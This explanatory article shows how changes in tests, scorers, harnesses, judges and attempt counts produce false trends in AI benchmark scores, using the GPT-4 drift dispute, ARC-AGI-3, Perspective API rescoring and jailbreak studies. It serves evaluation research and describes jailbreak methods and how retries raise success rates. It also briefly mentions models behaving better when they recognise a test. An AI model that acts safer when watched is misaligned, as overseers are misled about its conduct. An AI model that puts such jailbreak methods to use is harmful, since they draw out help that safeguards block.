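# Spurious trends in AI safety progress caused by changes in how it is measured

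## How a change of measurement can look like progress

Researchers track how capable and how safe AI systems are mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and forecasters chart them over time. People usually read a rising line as progress, but this is sound only if a score means the same thing throughout the chart. Often it doesn't, because people revise the tests. A *measurement change* is any change to the test items (such as dropping faulty questions), the marking, the tools and other software around the model, the number of attempts or the statistical analysis that can move a score without a change in the model.

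A change in measurement can make AI look safer, more dangerous, more capable or less capable than before. Even an unchanged test can mislead when models change how they typically respond. This happened in the summer of 2023, when many people came to believe that GPT-4 had become much worse.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots, or dated versions, of two OpenAI language models on the same tasks. The models were GPT-4, then the company's strongest, and the older GPT-3.5. On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming exercises from the website LeetCode, the share of GPT-4's answers that the site's automatic checker accepted fell from 52% to 10%. On 100 sensitive questions that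 a chatbot should not answer directly, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Scores on a set of visual puzzles barely changed.

The prime number results got the most attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with them and described a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save on computation. The company denied this, but the paper seemed to support the users' suspicion.

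Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, examined the data in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published in the newsletter now named AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%, without either doing any arithmetic. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was the product of two primes, and they excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not show that a number was composite. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite", while the GPT-3.5 snapshots showed the reverse pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four snapshots equally bad at the task. Even in the March transcripts, which looked impressive, the model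 did little real checking. It listed the possible factors and then said that none of them divided the number, without doing the division.

The programming result had a simpler cause. The June snapshot put formatting marks before and after its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. LeetCode's checker received the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Chen and colleagues had noticed the marks and suggested them as a possible explanation, but had not checked whether the code between them was correct.

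Both objections rest on a distinction between capability and behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a model gets its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that a company does not repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on later, cheaper fine-tuning, which companies redo regularly and which can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor found plenty of evidence in the paper that behaviour had changed, but none that capability had fallen.

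Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, mixing composite numbers in with the primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, a much smaller drop than before but still a large one. The March snapshot may have done better here than on Narayanan and Kapoor's harder set because composites with small factors are easier to spot. Chen and colleagues also stripped the surrounding text from the code before submitting it, and found that GPT-4 had improved from 52% in March to 70% in June.

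A task added in the revision supports the view that something real had changed. The models had to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when you repeatedly replace a number with the sum of its squared digits. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, its score rose from 27% to 32%, so the June snapshot had largely lost the benefit of the instruction. In another of the revision's tests, however, at least part of the change came from formatting. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% when it was used with software that looks up answers on Wikipedia, but the software could not read the March snapshot's answers even when they were correct.

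The reply did not challenge the figures on sensitive questions, which hold up fairly well, unlike the paper's most dramatic number. Chen and colleagues read and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. With that prompt added, it answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. One attack and a hundred questions are modest evidence, but they point to a real change in how the model behaved.

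### Splitting a difference in two

A little algebra makes disputes like this easier to sort out. Let A be an old model and B a new one, and let f1 be the old way of measuring and f2 the new way. Then f1(A) is the old model's score under the old measurement, and f2(B) is the new model's score under the new one. A chart that joins these two points shows the difference f2(B) − f1(A). Adding and subtracting f2(A), the old model's score under the new measurement, gives

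f2(B) − f1(A) = [f2(B) − f2(A)] + [f2(A) − f1(A)]

The model change is the bracket f2(B) − f2(A), which compares two models under one measurement, and the measurement change is the bracket f2(A) − f1(A), which compares two measurements of the same model.

Suppose a safety test reports the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Last year's model scored 60%. This year the testers adopt a new marking program, and this year's model scores 75%, a rise of 15 points on the chart. The testers then run the new program on last year's saved answers and get 72%. So only 3 of the 15 points come from the change of model (75 − 72), and the other 12 come from the change of marking program (72 − 60). If the old answers had scored 55% under the new program, the change of model would have added 20 points, the change of program would have subtracted 5, and the chart would have understated the improvement.

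The programming exercises supply real numbers, because Chen and colleagues marked both snapshots of both models both ways.

| Model and snapshot | Accepted as submitted | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2% | 48% |

Suppose someone had marked the March answers as submitted and the June answers after cleaning out stray text. GPT-3.5 would have appeared to jump from 22% to 48%, with 2 of those 26 points coming from changes in the model and 24 from the change in measurement. GPT-4 would have gone from 52% to 70%, and all 18 points would have come from changes in the model, because its March answers contained no stray text. Since the effect of cleaning differs between models, a forecaster cannot measure it once and subtract it from every model on the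 chart.

The split also depends on the order in which the two changes are made. If we score the new model under the old measurement first, the model change is f1(B) − f1(A) and the measurement change is f2(B) − f1(B). For GPT-3.5 these are −20 and +46. The sum is still 26, but the model now seems to have got much worse. Both answers are valid. A company that feeds the model's output straight into other software cares about code that runs as delivered, and by that standard GPT-3.5 did get worse. Anyone asking whether the model can program will prefer the cleaned version, in which it hardly changed. When the two orders disagree this badly, the result depends heavily on the choice of measurement, and the maker of a chart ought to state which one they chose.

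In practice, f2(A) is often missing. If only the marking has changed, testers can get it by *rescoring*, which means applying the new marking to the old model's saved outputs. If the prompts, tools or tasks have changed, they have to *rerun* the old model on the new version of the test. They can do this only while someone still offers the old model, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for just a few months. When neither method is possible, analysts can sometimes estimate f2(A) by *linking*, which converts scores from one version of a test to another.

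The algebra cannot show whether a test was a good one to begin with. The original prime-number test used the same 500 questions and the same marking in March and June, so its measurement change is zero and the entire fall of 95.2 points counts as model change. That is correct, since the model did start answering "no" where it had answered "yes", but the questions were a poor test of mathematics in both months.

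### What goes into a score

A *scorer* turns a model's output into a score. It can be a program such as LeetCode's checker, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories), a person or another language model. A *judge* is a scorer that decides whether a response counts as harmful or successful. Judges are usually language models, and they make mistakes.

*Contamination* means that test items, their answers or close copies of them were in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by picking the newest easy problems on LeetCode, for which the earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which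 Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of such recognition. Both are properties of the model, so they fall into the model-change bracket, even when the ability or conduct that the test is meant to measure has not changed.

A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software, prompts, tools and limits through which a model takes a test. It determines, for instance, what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 clearly showed how much this matters in 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

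ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tests models through two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter for the same model. The model's reasoning setting also mattered much more on the Standard harness, where scores across six settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

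In November 2026 the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's model trails by almost 9 points when both are tested on the standard setup, but appears to lead by 21 points when its score on the adapted setup is compared with Claude's on the standard one.

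Comparisons over time go wrong in the same way. ARC Prize's *Results* table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't state which harness produced each score. In that column, OpenAI's models rise from 7.78% in July 2026 (GPT-5.6) to 99.95% in September (GPT-6), but the July score comes from the Standard harness and the September score from the adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the rise is from about 8% to 62.7%, which accounts for roughly 55 of the 92 points. The other 37 come from using the adapter with GPT-6 Astra. Correcting for the change of harness therefore removes a good part of the jump but still leaves a large improvement in two months. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, scores with the adapter barely change because they are already close to 100%, while scores on the Standard harness rise another 7.6 points.

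OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the official setup had held GPT-5.6 Sol back by discarding its reasoning after each action and cutting off old parts of the conversation. The company wrote that its models learn in training to keep their reasoning and run that way in its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one approach without company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Both have a point, since the adapted score is the better guide for a customer who wants to know what a product can do, while someone comparing companies has good reason to want a common interface. ARC Prize has since committed to reporting both scores on its leaderboard with labels, so readers can at least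 avoid subtracting one kind from the other.

### When the test stays the same

If the items, scorer and harness all stay the same, any rise in the score comes from the models, but it may still have little to do with safety. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) counted construct validity among the hard problems of evaluating language models. The term comes from psychology and refers to whether a test measures the thing it is named after.

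In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a large set of safety benchmarks. They suspected that many of these mostly track general capability, so that any bigger and better-trained model will score as "safer". They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put each test on a common scale. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they computed the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by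 capabilities score, reversing benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer. At 100% the rankings agree perfectly, at 0% they have no consistent relation, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to score as less safe. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
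|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Even treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
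| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Correlations with the amount of computation used in training were similar (83.1% for TruthfulQA), which suggests that a developer could raise many of these scores simply by training a larger model. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it tracked capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions whose context makes the answer clear and others whose context leaves it open. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a correlation of −37.3%. The BBQ paper had presented the clear questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for still reporting results on the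 clear questions as a safety metric.

The mechanism is easiest to see in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Write c for the stated confidence and p for the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. The Brier score then splits into two terms:

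Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the (p − c)² term of the Brier score measures calibration. The p(1 − p) term shrinks as a model gets more accurate. A hypothetical model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A successor that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is just as well calibrated, but its score is 0.09. A chart of these scores would show the error falling by more than half with no change in calibration. Across the real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure built from the calibration term alone.

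With 26 models, a correlation of 33% is a loose estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about −6% to 64% by the usual approximation, so correlations in the middle of the range are hard to class as "low" or "high". Values near 80% or 90% can be called high with much more confidence. The study also compares models at roughly one time, whereas a trend is a change over years. And a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say, since a test that measures nothing would also have one.

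A gain can be real even when the score correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, the people who use them will read fewer misconceptions, which is a benefit. But it would be a mistake to credit safety research with that gain or to infer that overall risk has fallen. In this sample, the models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to know more about biological weapons, because both increased with capability.

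A benchmark can also stop being a safety benchmark even if its questions stay the same. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI, a language test built from examples that fooled the best models of the day, may once have measured a kind of robustness separate from general ability. By 2024, its correlation with capability was 81.5%. They recommend that developers recheck such correlations as new training methods come in.

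## Toxicity scores after updates to the Perspective API

Sometimes the scorer changes while the test and the models' outputs stay the same. This happened with Perspective API, a free online service that researchers have used since 2017 to measure toxic language. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs the service, which scores a short text from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, such as toxicity, insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

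### How the scores become a benchmark result

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the best-known toxicity test, uses Perspective both to select its prompts and to score models' continuations. It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cuts each sentence in half. A model gets the first half as a prompt and writes a continuation of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective then scores the continuation, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic.

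Models write something different each time, so Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt. Researchers summarise the scores in three ways:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among each prompt's continuations, then average over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5.
- Toxic fraction: the share of all continuations above 0.5.

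Suppose a model's five continuations of a prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.55. The maximum is 0.55 and the toxic fraction is 20%. If an update to Perspective lowers the last score to 0.45, the maximum drops by only 0.1, but the toxic fraction drops to zero. Small changes in scores near a cut-off can cause large changes in measures that use it.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that started with 30 models and included RealToxicityPrompts among its tests. HELM used 1,000 of the prompts with five continuations each, and its main toxicity measure was the toxic fraction. It added models after its launch in November 2022 without rescoring the earlier ones, so its toxicity table could mix scores from different versions of Perspective. Because HELM also counted identical continuations only once and used Perspective's score for one stretch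 of the text instead of the whole, its figures are not comparable with those of papers that followed the original procedure.

### The same outputs, scored again

Jigsaw retrains the model behind Perspective without giving users a version number, and has said that it cannot announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş et al., 2023) measured the effect of these updates by rescoring saved texts with Perspective and comparing the new scores with the published ones.

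Gehman and colleagues had scored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences by September 2020. When the sentences were rescored in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the text of the paper reporting the rescoring gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The average prompt's score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

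Some of this fall would probably have occurred even if Perspective had not become more lenient, because the dataset deliberately includes many sentences with high scores, and some of those scores were mistakes that a different version would not repeat. But the continuations that Gehman and colleagues had collected from five language models also scored lower than before, even though those had not been selected by score.

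In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models then on HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes of rank, since a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, which led to 21 changes of rank. The most recently added models kept the same scores, as expected if the date of scoring caused the changes. The table shows some of the results on toxic prompts, where rank 1 is the least toxic.

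| Model | Toxic fraction on HELM | Toxic fraction after rescoring | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| YaLM | 0.157 | 0.167 | 37 | 37 |

Most of the large changes were decreases, but YaLM's score rose by 0.01. Across all 37 models, the average change in toxic fraction was only about 0.002, according to the paper's full table (its text gives 0.018, apparently a misplaced decimal point). Such small shifts could reorder the leaderboard because 19 of the models had scores between 0.085 and 0.107. Those ranks were already uncertain, because HELM had at most 5,000 continuations per model. With that sample size, a toxic fraction of 9% has a standard error of at least 0.004, twice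 the change that moved Anthropic's model down five places. The fall for text-curie-001 is much harder to dismiss. Researchers at Cohere wrote the study, and the company's models held most of the top places both before and after the rescoring.

The size and even the direction of the correction also depend on whether the prompts are relabeled. Benchmarks usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and most researchers kept the 2020 labels for this split even when they scored new continuations. For text-curie-001, rescoring only the continuations lowers the toxic fraction on toxic prompts from 0.107 to 0.090, but relabeling the prompts as well raises it to 0.128. On non-toxic prompts, the fraction falls from 0.022 to 0.017 when only the continuations are rescored, and to 0.021 when the prompts are also relabeled.

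Relabelling the prompts raises both figures even though it changes no continuation's score. This is probably because the prompts that leave the toxic group are its mildest but still draw more toxic continuations than the typical non-toxic prompt, so moving them raises the average of both groups. Pozzobon and colleagues regard the fully rescored figures as correct. If they are, the common practice of combining old prompt labels with new continuation scores made models look less toxic than they should have.

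### How copying an old baseline creates a false gain

The updates did more damage in research on detoxification, which tries to stop a model from producing toxic text. A paper on a new method normally compares it with earlier ones, and copying their scores from an older paper saves work. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) scored their own method, UDDIA, and openly copied the scores for the other methods and for unmodified GPT-2 from *DExperts* (2021).

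Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs behind these comparisons, which covered methods published from 2019 onwards. The new figures below come from the same team's second paper, *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023). All the systems are based on GPT-2 Large and were given the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

| System | Expected maximum toxicity, published | Rescored | Toxicity probability, published | Rescored |
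|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.527 | 0.39 | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.24 | 0.172 | 0.04 |

Now imagine a detoxification method that does nothing at all and simply passes on what GPT-2 writes. Its inventor could still publish a striking result in 2023:

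1. Run the "new method" on the 10,000 prompts and score its output with the current Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity is about 0.39 and toxicity probability about 0.25.
2. Copy the scores of unmodified GPT-2, 0.527 and 0.520, from the 2021 paper.
3. Put the two rows in one table. The method seems to have cut expected maximum toxicity by 26% and toxicity probability by 52%.
4. Copy the row for DAPT as well, at 0.428 and 0.360. The method that does nothing now beats one that retrains the model on non-toxic text.

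The model is the same in both rows, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the change in measurement. A method that does reduce toxicity would have its effect overstated by the same amount. If Perspective had become stricter instead, an effective method could have looked useless.

UDDIA's comparison with GeDi contains a milder form of the error. In the published table, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity is 0.031 lower than GeDi's. When the same version of the API scores both sets of outputs, UDDIA gets 0.236 and GeDi 0.24, so most or all of that gap came from the different scoring dates. UDDIA's score had dropped by almost a tenth within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain it.

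But UDDIA did reduce toxicity. After rescoring, it still beats unmodified GPT-2 by a wide margin, as do DAPT and GeDi, and it keeps a small lead over GeDi on toxicity probability. Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most toxic, and UDDIA averaged 1.20 against 1.66 for GPT-2. Their claim that the method keeps text fluent does not depend on Perspective. The old scores understated DAPT's benefit, showing a 31% cut in toxicity probability compared with 64% after rescoring.

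The results table of *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) still gives GPT-2 the 2021 scores of 0.527 and 0.520. How much this made the paper's own method look better by comparison depends on when that method's outputs were scored. *DESTEIN* (2024) instead followed Pozzobon and colleagues and re-evaluated the older scores to make the comparison fair.

These comparisons isolate measurement change unusually well. Unlike the answers in the dispute over GPT-4, the texts here are identical to the letter. The model, the prompts, the harness and the luck of sampling cannot explain any difference between the two scores of a saved output, which leaves only the scorer. (DExperts does not appear in the table because the team ran it afresh, so its new score also reflects new text.)

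### Is the newer scorer simply better?

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its model. Slurs and coded language change, and in Jigsaw's early tests Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Many of the new scores look like corrections. The score for the harmless prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The biggest increases were for prompts with obscene words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the old version had missed.

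These are the most extreme of about 10,000 cases, though, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not check the rest against human judgement. Gehman and colleagues had compared the 2020 version with their own ratings of 100 GPT-2 outputs and found 80% agreement, but that does not show how well later versions match human ratings.

If the newer version is more accurate, GPT-2's published scores were probably too high, and the right response is to lower the starting point of the chart. Comparisons that use the newer version for every model also become more trustworthy. But subtracting a new score from an old one is still wrong, however accurate the newer version is, because the difference includes the effect of changing the scorer as well as any change in the models.

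Rescoring everything with one version does not remove every problem either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers have also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data. A model trained on the filtered data has learned from text that Perspective rated as non-toxic, sometimes wrongly, and the same service then scores the model's output.

### After the service closes

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new models with Perspective or check old scores unless Jigsaw releases the underlying models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

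Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results to preserve some of Perspective's scores. The archive contains scores, dates and record identifiers, but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets. Perspective doesn't provide a version number, so the date is the only clue to which version produced a score. If Jigsaw updated the service that summer, the archive contains scores from more than one version.

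Whether older scores can still be linked to newer ones depends on what people saved. The RealToxicityPrompts sentences are the easiest to link, because the same texts have scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. An analyst could use them to estimate how a typical 2020 score translates to the 2026 scale. The estimate would be rough for web sentences and worse for model outputs, because the updates changed scores by different amounts for different systems. DAPT's toxicity probability fell by three quarters and PPLM's by about half, so no single conversion factor fits both.

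The 37 HELM models have a common set of scores from April 2023, so they can be compared with one another. Their outputs are not among the datasets that Hartmann and colleagues list, so anyone who wants to rescore them on the 2026 scale has until the end of December. After that, a researcher with the saved outputs can still score old and new models with a different scorer. This would allow a sound comparison on a new scale, but it would not show how Perspective would have scored the new models.

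If a paper published only average scores and no outputs, its scores cannot be reliably linked to later ones. Comparisons within the paper still hold for that version of Perspective if every system was scored at the same time. Using percentage improvements instead of raw scores does not solve the problem, as DAPT's jump from 31% to 64% shows.

A replacement for the Perspective API could cause the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's free moderation service offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and the model under that name can change. They recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version. For leaderboards that keep using a hosted scorer, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a control set of texts whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, the older models need rescoring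 too.

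## Jailbreak success rates under different judges and numbers of attempts

The updates to Perspective changed only the scorer. Jailbreak studies often differ in both the judge they use and the number of attempts they allow, and either difference can turn a low score into a high one without any change in the model.

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR). Researchers try an attack on each request in a list of harmful ones, and a judge decides whether the model gave help that it should have refused. If a company's newer models have lower ASRs than its older ones, readers tend to conclude that its safeguards have improved.

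Despite its name, the attack success rate (ASR) is normally the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, not the percentage of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress this because it lets researchers raise the ASR just by allowing more attempts. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests 50 times, and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them and never on the other 40, the ASR is 60%, although only 60 of the 5,000 attempts (1.2%) worked.

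### What extra attempts do to the rate

Say that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success and 392 attempts have a 98% chance, even though the model is just as likely to refuse each time.

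The figure of 392 comes from a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and passed it to the judge. For GCG, they judged a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger attack, but this comparison is not enough to establish that.

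Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The original paper had credited the jailbreak's success to the sampling settings, which control how random a model's wording is. They found that the ASR for one response stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose with randomness. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and many of those requests then succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

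This makes it hard to convert an ASR from one attempt limit to another, because the formula applies to one request at a time and the ASR doesn't show how p varies between requests. If p is 0.01 for every request, the ASR is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392. If p is 0.02 for half the requests and zero for the rest, the ASR is still 1% with one attempt, but only 50% with 392.

Chu and colleagues' survey of 17 attacks had a similar mismatch. It allowed each attack about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline sent each request only once, without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the survey's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered, 50 times each, with a setting that made the model's outputs very random. The ASR was 0.83. In the survey, the best attack on that model had scored 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two teams did not use identical judges, so 0.83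 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. But much of the success that the survey credited to the attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

The right attempt limit depends on what is being measured. A real attacker can usually try again, so the ASR for many attempts is a better measure of what a determined person could get out of a model than the ASR for one attempt, which is more useful for estimating how often a model complies when someone asks once.

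### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They marked the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of stock refusals.
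- A classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, applies a published rubric called StrongREJECT, which asks whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

The table shows four of the attacks and the average for all eight. Each figure for a single attack covers 150 cases, or 50 requests to each of three models.

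| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation method ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier selected and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help the user.

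For the other attacks, it is harder to say which judge is right. The classifier gives translation a much higher success rate than the rubric does and DeepInception a much lower one, so it is not simply stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses and did not check how accurately Qwen3-30B applied the rubric. They also used that model to help construct two of the attacks, so the rubric scores are not fully independent.

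*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judging methods from earlier papers with human labels on the same 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. The sample left out obvious refusals, and the human labels counted a response as a success only if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely. The published accuracy figures imply that the human labels contained 73 successes (22%), while one of the older methods found none and another found 305 (92%). The disagreement would be smaller in an ordinary test, which would include plain refusals that most judges handle well. Even so, researchers had published results using these methods, so a difference between the attack success rates in two papers may reflect their use of different judges.

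### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

Let a be the true success rate when the attacker gets one attempt per request. Out of all requests, a share a are real successes, and the judge counts TPR·a of them. The remaining share, 1 − a, are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR·(1 − a) of those. Adding the two gives

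expected ASR = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
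| Judge's true positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge tends to miss successful jailbreaks on System 1 and to count failed attempts as successes on System 2, so System 2 looks 14 points worse. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

Jailbreak judges are more accurate on some models than on others, often because of how the models write. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both often misclassified as compliance. They rarely made this mistake on other models. LeetCode's checker made a similar mistake when it rejected GPT-4's code because of formatting marks.

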